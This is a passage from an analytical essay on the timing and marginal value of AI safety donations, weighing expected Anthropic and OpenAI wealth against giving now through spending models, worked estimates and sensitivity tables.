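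Political budgets can also grow very fast. Anthropic gave its $40 million within six months, and Leading the Future claims to have raised more than three times as much. One billionaire could quickly double the lobbying budget in this example with personal money. This is a good reason not to treat politics as permanently neglected. A donor should check what other political donors are doing this year, because an estimate from last year may be useless, and one from before an election almost certainly is.

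It is less clear that the extra money would do much good. A commenter quoted in Transformer warned that opponents could easily portray groups with AI industry funding as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders." A safety law might then lose support because of who proposed it. More spending can also provoke opponents to spend more. In the contest model, raising the advocates' budget from $50 million to $125 million increases their chance of winning from 29% to 50% if their opponents' spending stays the same. If the opponents also add $75 million, the chance rises only to 38%, a gain of about ten points for $150 million in combined extra spending.

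## Whether money later can replace money now

A donor whose shares unlock in late 2027 can't use them to fund lobbying on a bill that Congress voted on that summer. Most research has no such deadline, so a dollar in 2028 could more plausibly replace a dollar in 2026. The 1/x rule assumes that later money can replace money now, so a fortune that arrives in 2028 lowers the value of giving today. But if it can't, today's work can remain badly underfunded even though the field's donors are extremely rich.

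### Kaufman's argument for giving early

In December 2025, biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman was deciding whether to dip into his savings and donate more than his usual 50%. Anthropic was reportedly considering going public, and he thought its staff might soon have billions of dollars to give away. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), he imagines having $200,000 to give to his favorite charity, which will get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving the second $100,000 now would raise this year's funding by 9%, while holding it until next year would raise that year's by only 1%.

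If each year's funding has logarithmic returns, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next year. With the curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, where returns diminish more slowly, it does about 2.3 times as much. Kaufman should give now in both cases.

This conclusion depends on treating each year as a separate pool. If the two years form a single pool, both plans bring the total to $11.2 million, so the timing makes no difference. The $10 million would then also cut the value of a dollar given today to about 9% of what it would otherwise be, whereas in Kaufman's example it reduces the value of only next year's gifts.

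The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a dollar next year can do a fraction s of the work that a dollar could do this year. With ten times as much money coming next year:

> value left in a dollar given today = 1 ÷ (1 + 10s)

Today's dollar keeps all of its value if s is 0, half if s is 0.1, and 9% if s is 1. So even if later money is a poor substitute, it can make today's money much less valuable, provided there is enough of it.

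A commenter on the forum copy of Kaufman's post objected that large funders should already have moved their money to the years when it does the most good. Coefficient Giving can do this to some extent by spending its own capital faster now and leaving later years to the new donors. In that way, money that Anthropic's staff can't yet access reduces the need for gifts today. If Coefficient Giving timed its spending perfectly, Kaufman's giving early would have no advantage over giving later.

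Later money evidently wasn't a substitute for money given in 2025. The field's philanthropic funding is set to more than triple from 2025 to 2026, even though most Anthropic shares are still locked up. If each year's funding is a separate pool with logarithmic returns, a dollar given in December 2025 did more than three times as much good as one given in 2026. Kaufman was right that money was about to become less scarce, although most of the increase came from Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, not from the donors he had in mind.

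Kaufman's follow-up, *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), reports that his household gave away 81% of its 2025 income. He still thought early money could help organizations prepare for later money, but his main reason for giving was now that he expected very powerful AI soon. He gave about a 55% chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028, mostly because of AI. His savings would improve his family's life only if AI turned out not to matter much, which he thought was getting unlikely. This reasoning doesn't directly apply to a foundation, because a foundation can still give later what it doesn't give now, while Kaufman was choosing between charity and his own savings.

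### Building organizations before the money arrives

Coefficient Giving says it is growing faster partly because it expects a wave of new donations. It doesn't know how much money will come or when, but organizations need time to hire people and make plans, so it considers resources received today worth more than resources received in two years.

A research group of 20 people might be able to at most double its staff each year without becoming dysfunctional. If it gets money now, it could have 160 people in three years. Waiting a year for the money would leave it with at most 80 by the same date, however large the grant, and it could use only about half as much new money at that point.

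If Coefficient Giving spent more now and the donations it expects didn't arrive, it would have less capital and larger grantees to support. Open Philanthropy was in roughly that position after FTX failed. Coefficient Giving says most of its AI work is worth doing even if powerful AI takes longer than it expects. That limits the loss, but grantees would still need money for salaries.

*We need unhobbled donors*, a May 2026 post by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, argues more broadly for giving quickly. It says that a young person choosing now between safety work and making AI more powerful may have already chosen by 2028, and that the first people to frame an issue influence how everyone else discusses it. The post also predicts that new large funders will at first choose among existing organizations, so a small donor who funds a founder today helps determine what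 those funders can support later.

The same post suggests ways to bring later money forward. Anthropic employees could borrow against their future giving. One donor could fund AI safety now in return for another's later gift to a different cause. A large funder could also pay a rebate to the first backers of projects it later expands. If donors did these things on a large scale, expected money would become a much better substitute for money in hand, so today's work would be less neglected.

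### When early work attracts later work

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report contains a second model that goes further than Kaufman's example. He assumes that the total work ever done on a problem grows exponentially, because existing work draws in more people. Someone who raises the total by 1% today then leaves it 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the world needs the solution in five years or fifty. In the notation of the 1/x rule:

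> chance of success from one extra dollar = 1 ÷ (h × w)

Here h is the work done so far, and w is again the width of the range of plausible costs. The formula no longer includes future spending. Suppose the field has spent $3.5 billion to date, as Manifund's grant database suggests, and will spend another $56.4 billion before its deadline. An extra dollar today is then worth about 17 times as much as the 1/x rule implies.

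Cotton-Barratt applied this growth model to the same choice as before, between preparing for AI that comes within 20 years (the early problem) and for AI that comes later (the late problem). His colleagues' median guess was that the late problem had already received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying by their estimate that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI gives 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about one and a half times as valuable. Under the 1/x rule, work on the early problem had been about three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the right answer lies somewhere between the two models.

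The growth model fits people better than money. Funding for safety fellowships did not cause Anthropic's value to reach $1.5 trillion, but today's fellows can supervise the next group, and today's research institutes can train the founders of new ones. Future wealth is therefore a weaker reason to give up training researchers than to give up buying them more computing power. Cotton-Barratt also assumes that growth continues until the deadline, which he calls probably unrealistic. If the supply of talented newcomers runs out earlier, a head start will matter less.

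### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate how fast donors should spend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. They published the paper 18 days before FTX went bankrupt.

In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Doubling a year's research spending produces 23% more progress, and doubling the spending on influence produces 15% more. Research loses value slowly as it goes out of date, while influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as preparation improves. A computer then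 searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible dates when AGI might arrive.

They estimated the starting capital by adding Forbes's figures of $17 billion for Bankman-Fried and $8.2 billion for Moskovitz to $7.1 billion from other donors. They assumed that roughly 15% of the total was for AI safety and rounded the result down to $4 billion. They expected this capital to grow by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes no more than that.

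The table shows the best average annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. It shows a range where the text gives more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3% of their money a year, which was too little in every case. AGI's arrival date matters most when safety is hard. If AGI is close, the funder has little reason to save money, because there may be no chance to spend it later. If AGI is decades away, early spending may not get far up the S-shaped curve, and it can be better to let the money grow first.

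The recommended spending rate fell a lot when Cook replaced his single guesses with ranges. The best constant rate was then 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best rates were about 8% until then and 6% afterwards. He ran only a few simulations and warned that reliable results would require more. In an earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeded 5%, even with an aggressive timeline. In all these models, donors should spend faster when AGI is closer, but how much faster varies widely between them.

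Cook and Corlouer also tested how the size of the fortune changes the result. Raising the starting money from $400 million to $4 billion added 0.225 to the model's score, which is the chance of success with a discount for other dangers. Going from $4 billion to $40 billion added 0.351. With logarithmic returns, the two gains would have been equal. An average dollar in the higher range added about a sixth as much as one in the lower range, while under the 1/x rule it would have added a tenth as much. This is weak evidence because the inputs are so uncertain, but it again suggests that new money lowers the value of a dollar somewhat more slowly than the rule implies.

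In an alternative version of the model, the funder has a stock of "capacity", such as skills and trust, that grows if left alone but can be used up on immediate safety work. The funder uses the most capacity after the most likely date for AGI, and a reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the EA Forum asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer found the result understandable, because capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI falls. Their explanation makes sense if AGI is late, but it relies on capacity growing by 20–40% every year.

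Much has changed since 2022. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion was Bankman-Fried's and soon vanished. Cook and Corlouer cited a median forecast of 2040 for AGI, whereas Coefficient Giving now says many experts think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Their model also excludes new donors, because the funder's capital grows only in proportion to its current size. They ran preliminary tests with new funders and doubted that including them would change much, but the Anthropic and OpenAI money is many times larger than the model's starting capital.

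The largest funder now spends much faster. If Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune is still about $17 billion and 30–50% of it is for longtermist causes, committing $1 billion to AI in a year uses up roughly 12–20% of the longtermist share. That is close to the model's recommended rate for medium difficulty and a median date of 2040, and well below the 30% rate for 2030.

### The argument for holding on to the money

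Waiting is better if money can do much more later, and William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that it can in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a mid-2026 Forethought podcast episode. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems improve AI so fast that progress speeds up enormously. They think a donor who invests with an explosion in mind could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100 before spending it. Difficulty hiring slows the growth of organizations today, but once AI can fully replace human workers, a donor could buy as much labor as they could afford. They also argue that donors can still spend usefully after AGI arrives, since much of the most useful work may happen during the explosion.

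Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replied in August. In a draft that Manifund had seen, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought 30–50% was better. Spread evenly, that is about 1.5% a year against 9–15%, so MacAskill's figure is below even the lowest rate in Cook and Corlouer's table. (Manifund runs a grantmaking platform, so it would probably handle more money if donors gave sooner.)

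Its best argument is that other future donors already own AI shares. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all funding. If they wait until their investments have grown tenfold, they can give $10 billion. But the $100 billion a year that others may soon give will have grown tenfold too, to $1 trillion, so the donor would supply about 1% of the total.

Manifund's numbers overstate the effect for AI safety, because $100 billion a year is the high end of an estimate for all causes. If 5% of it went to AI safety, other donors would be giving $50 billion a year after the tenfold growth. The patient donor would then supply 17% of the total, still two-thirds less than their share would have been without waiting.

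A donor who waits may also choose better. In a forum discussion about selling AI shares, one person regretted having put money in a DAF a year earlier, because they now thought the best opportunities were not 501(c)(3) charities. Another gave an example with made-up numbers. A donor might value $1 for their favorite project now as much as $1.70 for the same project in a year, but only as much as $1.40 in a year that they could give to anything, because they might have found something better by then. That donor should wait if they expect returns above 40%, rather than 70%. Manifund responds that donors learn by making grants and seeing what works. If they all wait for better information, nobody will produce much of it.

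A mid-2026 LessWrong post proposed using the savings to buy compute during the intelligence explosion so that AI systems could do huge amounts of safety research. The author expected more than $100 billion, in present value, to become available for AI safety. Funding the field's nonprofits until superintelligence would take only about $7 billion, assuming that each year nonprofit spending grows 1.6-fold and donors' investments double. With returns of 10% a year, five years of the same spending would cost about $22 billion, which would still leave most of the money unspent.

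Yet the same author thinks the field spends too little now. By the post's rough estimates, giving an extra $1 billion to today's nonprofits would lower the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. Saving it for compute would lower the chance by 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 points if donors invest exceptionally well. A dollar given today therefore does about 1.5 to 4 times as much good as a dollar saved for compute. If returns are logarithmic, the two would become equally good once the field's annual spending rose from the post's figure of $1.6 billion to between $2.4 billion and $6 billion. Someone can therefore favor saving most of a very large fortune and still want donors to give much faster than they do now.

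Nobody knows whether donors will be able to buy much compute at that point, because AI companies may want all of it for themselves. Cook and Corlouer were pessimistic about last-minute research because they expected only a few people, perhaps inside the leading AI company, to have the information and tools to do it. They guessed that doubling the money would add only about 3.5% to the rate of progress. The LessWrong proposal works only if outsiders can rent strong AI systems and know which questions to give them.

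### Timelines, returns and the order of the work

High investment returns favor waiting only if they exceed the growth in what other donors spend. If a donor's investments triple by 2029 while the field's annual spending grows fivefold, waiting achieves about 60% as much as giving now, assuming logarithmic returns to spending. But spending may grow more slowly than wealth, as it has for most signers of the Giving Pledge. If Anthropic's founders get richer and give slowly, a donor who waits could find the field almost as short of money in 2029 as it is now, and would have far more to give. Evidence that the new donors will give slowly therefore strengthens the case for saving, as well as being a reason to count less of their money.

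Timelines matter because money takes time to have an effect. If AGI is 15 years away, a new institute founded in 2028 can do nearly everything one founded in 2026 could. If AGI is two years away, the later institute may still be hiring when the critical decisions are made. Compute is an exception because it is usable almost as soon as a donor buys it.

Whether money later can replace money now also depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. Suppose a safety technique needs four rounds of experiments, each lasting six months and building on the last. A team that starts in mid-2026 finishes in mid-2028. A team that starts a year later with ten times the money can run more experiments in each round, but it still finishes in mid-2029. Cook and Corlouer found that donors should spend faster if research is highly sequential, although the result surprised them and they couldn't yet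 explain it.

Future AI models could shorten some of these steps, perhaps doing a year of theoretical work or coding in days. But they can't make a legislator trust a new group any sooner, or show how a testing law works in practice before anyone has passed one. MacAskill worries that his argument could fail if giving well on a large scale depends on real-world learning that AI labor can't speed up. Later money is therefore a fairly good substitute for today's spending on computation and theory, but a poor one for spending on starting organizations, training supervisors and building political relationships.

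MacAskill also makes an exception for spending that prepares donors to give more effectively later, which he thinks will often look best. Manifund replies that ordinary grants mostly do this already, because they build organizations and experience. If so, the two sides disagree more about how many good grants there are than about which to make. MacAskill thinks today's opportunities might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year, well below what the field expects to commit in 2026.

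The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, as Forethought acknowledges. Someone with $100,000 can give all of it to one promising new project this year, and the last dollar will do nearly as much good as the first. Someone with $10 billion would run out of such projects with much of the money still unspent.

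## Counting commitments at a discount: a worked estimate

A donor with $100,000 still has to decide whether to give it to AI safety at all. One way to decide is to count every commitment at a discount, which depends on how likely it is to arrive, how much of it is for the work in question, and how much people can use before the world needs the results. In symbols:

> usable sum = size of commitment × share for this work × part usable in time
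>
> value left in a dollar = (1 − p) + p × B ÷ (B + usable sum)

Here p is the chance that the money arrives, and B is what the field would spend without it. The first line omits p because, as Cotton-Barratt showed, we should average the value of a dollar over the possible outcomes rather than average the amount of money.

### How much of Anthropic will pay for AI safety

The LessWrong post that proposed saving money for compute also includes a guess at how much of Anthropic's equity will fund good AI safety work.

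| Owners | Share of the company | Part that goes to good AI safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 24% | 14% | 3.4% |
| Investors | 66% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.4% |

The 3.5% for investors comes from assuming that AI safety philanthropists hold 5% of the investors' shares and will donate 70% of that effectively. The post rounds a little differently, gets 7.5%, and then lowers it to 7%. It calls the numbers quick guesses and tells readers not to defer to them.

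Anthropic's listing lets us check some of these figures. The founders' pledge of 80% is worth $112 billion, so they own about $140 billion, or 9% of the company, which fits the table well. The staff figure of 24% looks too high. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options at an average price of $2.91 and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the listing price, these were worth close to $250 billion, or about 16% of the company. This count might leave out shares that staff already own outright, so it doesn't refute the 24%.

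The pledges are a bigger problem. The post assumes that staff have pledged 65% of their stake, which would be $234 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes cites comes to only about $66 billion at the listing price, even with the company match. If about a fifth of the pledged money still goes to good AI safety work (14 out of 65, as in the post), the staff contribution falls from 3.4% of the company to about 1%, and the total falls to 5%.

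The investor line is the hardest to check. It implies that AI safety philanthropists own 3.3% of Anthropic, worth about $50 billion. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors, so this is possible, but the stake would be worth almost three times the rest of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. About 5% to 7% of the company seems a reasonable guess for the total.

### Whether the donors will mostly fund their own side

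The post counts only donations that its author expects to be useful, and not everyone agrees about which those are. One reader replied that most money from Anthropic shareholders would probably fund the kind of inoffensive safety research that AI companies already do in-house, because the shareholders are too optimistic about making AI safe without a pause.

The groups that check Anthropic's work have a related problem. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends outside reviewers and requires them to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for those reviewers, as Transformer reported. A reviewer that gets most of its budget from people who own Anthropic shares has a reason to be lenient, even if no donor ever complains.

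The main reply is that Anthropic's people don't all give as this objection predicts. The company has said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and some employees already donate to politicians who want stricter rules. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, employees had made 302 political donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. Donors gave an average of more than $12,500 each, and the largest sums appeared to go to candidates who favored tighter AI safeguards than their rivals.

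That average implies only about 70 donors at a company that now has 5,300 employees. The donations are good evidence that a few wealthy staff will give money to support regulation, but weak evidence about everyone else. Supporting a candidate who wants safety testing is also very different from funding a campaign to stop building powerful AI.

I think the objection is mostly right about where the money will go, but that isn't a reason to ignore the money. Someone who wants to fund mainstream technical research should expect more competition than they would from the average figure, while someone who wants a pause in AI development should count almost none of the committed money.

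### Other estimates of how much will arrive

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated $37 billion a year for giving of all kinds. Ransohoff added about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, all at May 2026 valuations, and assumed that donors would like to spend 10% of the $370 billion total each year. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15% a year, the figure would be about $111 billion, which is roughly where the $100 billion at the top of the range comes from.

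In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient Giving's Berger thought the asset figure and the 10% were both reasonable rough estimates, but that the range of outcomes was much wider than one would guess from a single number. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist with long experience of philanthropy, said that even rich people have tended to give away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion a year.

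Reich's rate seems too low for money that a charity already owns, because it describes what people do with private fortunes. It could easily be right for the founders, who still own their shares. Reich also gave a reason to expect faster giving: donors who believe AI will soon make the world rich have little reason to save their charitable money for later.

To compare Ransohoff's $37 billion with the field's budget, we need the share that will go to AI safety. The LessWrong guesses imply that about a fifth of the pledged money will go to good AI safety work, which is $7.4 billion a year. Chuzeville's model applies successive discounts to the same kinds of assets and gives a similar result. In its base case, $0.41 billion reaches AI safety in 2027, then $6.84 billion in 2028 and about the same every year until 2035. The two estimates rely on many of the same assets, so their agreement is weaker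 evidence than it seems.

Chuzeville also estimated how much of this the field could use responsibly in 2028, and got only $0.92 billion, which is 4.2 times the model's 2025 baseline. This limit is probably too low, because by Manifund's broader count the field is set to more than triple in 2026 alone.

David Reinstein used AI tools to build a model that covers a shorter period. In *Live models & dashboards of anticipated ~AI-wealth going to ~EA*, The Unjournal (bot) and david_reinstein (2026) report the model's median estimate that $0.83 billion of AI wealth will have reached AI safety and effective altruism causes by the end of 2027, with an 80% range of $0.16 billion to $3.0 billion. These percentiles come from the model's assumptions, not from a record of past forecasts, and Reinstein doesn't present them as confidence intervals in the usual statistical sense. But the low median makes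 sense given the lock-up. A charity planning its 2027 budget shouldn't expect much help from the new fortunes, even if more money arrives later.

### The estimate for the whole field

Every input in this calculation is illustrative. Seven percent of $1.5 trillion is $105 billion. Suppose the field can use a fifth of that, or $21 billion, within four years, and there is a 70% chance that this money arrives. Without it, the field would spend $1.6 billion a year, or $6.4 billion over the four years.

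If the money arrives, total spending rises to $27.4 billion and an extra dollar keeps 6.4/27.4, or 23%, of its value. If it doesn't, the dollar keeps all of its value. The average is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 23%, which is about 46%.

A dollar given today is therefore worth a little less than half what it would be worth without the Anthropic money. A guaranteed $7.4 billion would have the same effect, so each dollar of the $105 billion counts as about seven cents.

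The $21 billion is close to the amount Chuzeville's base case projects will arrive by the end of 2030, although that model counts the OpenAI Foundation and leaves out Anthropic's staff and investors. The Manifold forecasters' rescaled median was lower, at $13 billion. If a fifth of that went to good AI safety work, the field would get $2.6 billion and a dollar would keep 71% of its value. Their market probably misses many gifts, but it suggests that 46% is too low.

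The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Value left in a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the money arrives | 40% to 95% | 69% to 27% |
| Anthropic's value | $0.3 trillion to $3 trillion | 72% to 39% |
| Part usable within four years | 5% to 50% | 68% to 38% |
| How fast returns diminish (η) | 0.375 to 1 | 71% to 46% |
| Share for AI safety | 3% to 15% | 59% to 39% |
| Spending without the new money | $3.2B to $14.8B | 39% to 59% |

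The $14.8 billion assumes that ordinary spending keeps growing by 60% a year, which is the recent growth rate in the LessWrong post.

The chance of arrival matters most. Halving it raises the result from 46% to 73%. The estimate multiplies Anthropic's value, the share for AI safety and the usable part together, so halving any one of them raises the result to only 57%. Increasing them matters even less, since the result can't fall below the 30% chance that nothing arrives. At the price on the morning of December 4, the $105 billion would have been about $145 billion, and the result would have fallen by only three percentage points.

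The money is unlikely to arrive either in full or not at all. Suppose instead that the field has a 20% chance of getting nothing, a 30% chance of $5 billion, a 30% chance of $21 billion and a 20% chance of $60 billion. The result is still 46%. Adding three years of the $3.17 billion a year that Chuzeville expects from the OpenAI Foundation would lower it only to 42%, assuming that both sources pay out or neither does.

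### The estimate for lobbying and elections

The answer is quite different for political work, because the field spends much less on it and because the law and the donors' own rules keep most of the new money out.

| Illustrative input | Whole field | Lobbying and elections |
|---|---|---|
| Spending over four years without the new money | $6.4B | $0.4B |
| Part of the $105 billion usable in time | 20% | 0.5% |
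| Usable sum | $21B | $0.525B |
| Chance of arrival | 70% | 50% |
| Value left if the money arrives | 23% | 43% |
| Value left on average | 46% | 72% |

The chance of arrival is lower because much of the money that can legally go to politics belongs to the founders, whose pledges are the least certain. The calculation leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, whose shares Anthropic won't use for politics.

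Even 0.5% may be too high. It would be about 600 times what Anthropic's employees had given to political campaigns by the end of March 2026, although most of them couldn't sell many shares then. At 0.1%, a dollar for political work would keep 90% of its value.

Small errors in the usable part matter a lot for lobbying and elections because the existing budget is so small. An extra $500 million would lower the estimate there from 72% to 64%, but would barely change the estimate for the whole field. An average founder could supply the $500 million by selling less than 3% of their shares.

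These percentages also don't show whether political work was a good use of money to begin with, and keeping 72% of a small value can easily be worse than keeping 46% of a large one.

### What could make the estimate wrong

Some of the money is probably counted twice. Investors supply almost a third of the 7%, or about $7 billion of the $21 billion, and some of them already fund the field. For example, future grants from the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake could be part of the $1.6 billion a year the baseline assumes. If the baseline already includes all of the investors' money, only $14 billion is new and a dollar keeps 52% of its value.

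The baseline depends on the same share prices as the new money. If AI shares crash, both Anthropic's staff and the field's existing donors will have less to give. Suppose that whenever the new money fails to arrive, ordinary spending also falls by a quarter, to $4.8 billion. An extra dollar would then be worth a third more than before in the outcome where it already mattered most. This raises the overall result from 46% to 56%.

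Donors also react to one another. Coefficient Giving is already spending faster because it expects the new money. If that raised the field's ordinary spending from $6.4 billion to $10 billion over the four years, an extra dollar would keep 64% of its value even if none of the new money came. The average would fall to 34%.

Once Anthropic's donors fund technical research, older funders might instead move to causes that the newcomers ignore, which would offset part of the increase. Small donors might leave too, especially if they believe estimates like this one. I don't know which of these effects will be largest, and the simple formula includes none of them.

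A more basic problem is that the formula treats all AI safety funding as one pool. Suppose the critics are right about the donors' tastes, and $20 billion of the $21 billion goes to technical research, which already gets $5 billion over the four years. The remaining $1 billion goes to everything else, which already gets $1.4 billion. With the same 70% chance of arrival, a dollar for technical research keeps 44% of its value and a dollar for everything else keeps 71%. The single figure of 46% is therefore about right for technical research but much too low for everything else.

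Splitting the field further would help, but each part needs its own guesses, and each split leaves less evidence to base them on. For example, there is some information about how much Anthropic's employees have pledged, but hardly any about how much they will give to think tanks in Europe.

### Whether this is false precision

A number like 46% looks far more exact than guesses can justify. A dollar keeps 90% of its value if the chance of arrival, the share for AI safety and the usable part are all at the low end of their ranges in the table, and 10% if all three are at the high end. That range covers most of the possible answers. The inputs would all have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either extreme, but people who are too optimistic about one might well be too optimistic about the others.

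Anyone who skips the calculation is still guessing. Ignoring the new money amounts to assuming it has no chance of being useful in time. Counting all $105 billion assumes that it will certainly arrive and that the field can use every dollar within four years, which would leave today's dollar with about 6% of its value. Both positions are more extreme than any result in the table, and both are hard to defend once their assumptions are written down.

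The estimate also doesn't need to be precise to be useful. Suppose a donor thinks that, without the new money, a dollar for AI safety would do ten times as much good as a dollar for malaria. Even if AI safety keeps only 27% of its value, the lowest figure in the table, a dollar for it would still do 2.7 times as much good. A donor who thought AI safety was 1.2 times as good would do more good by giving to malaria even at 72%, the highest figure. The exact figure matters only to donors whose original ratio was between about 1.4 and 3.7.

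Those donors have good reason to doubt that 46% is accurate to the percentage point, and they might do better to split their giving or wait for more evidence than to follow the formula. Grant records should provide some of that evidence by the end of 2027, as they start to show how quickly the new donors give and what they fund.
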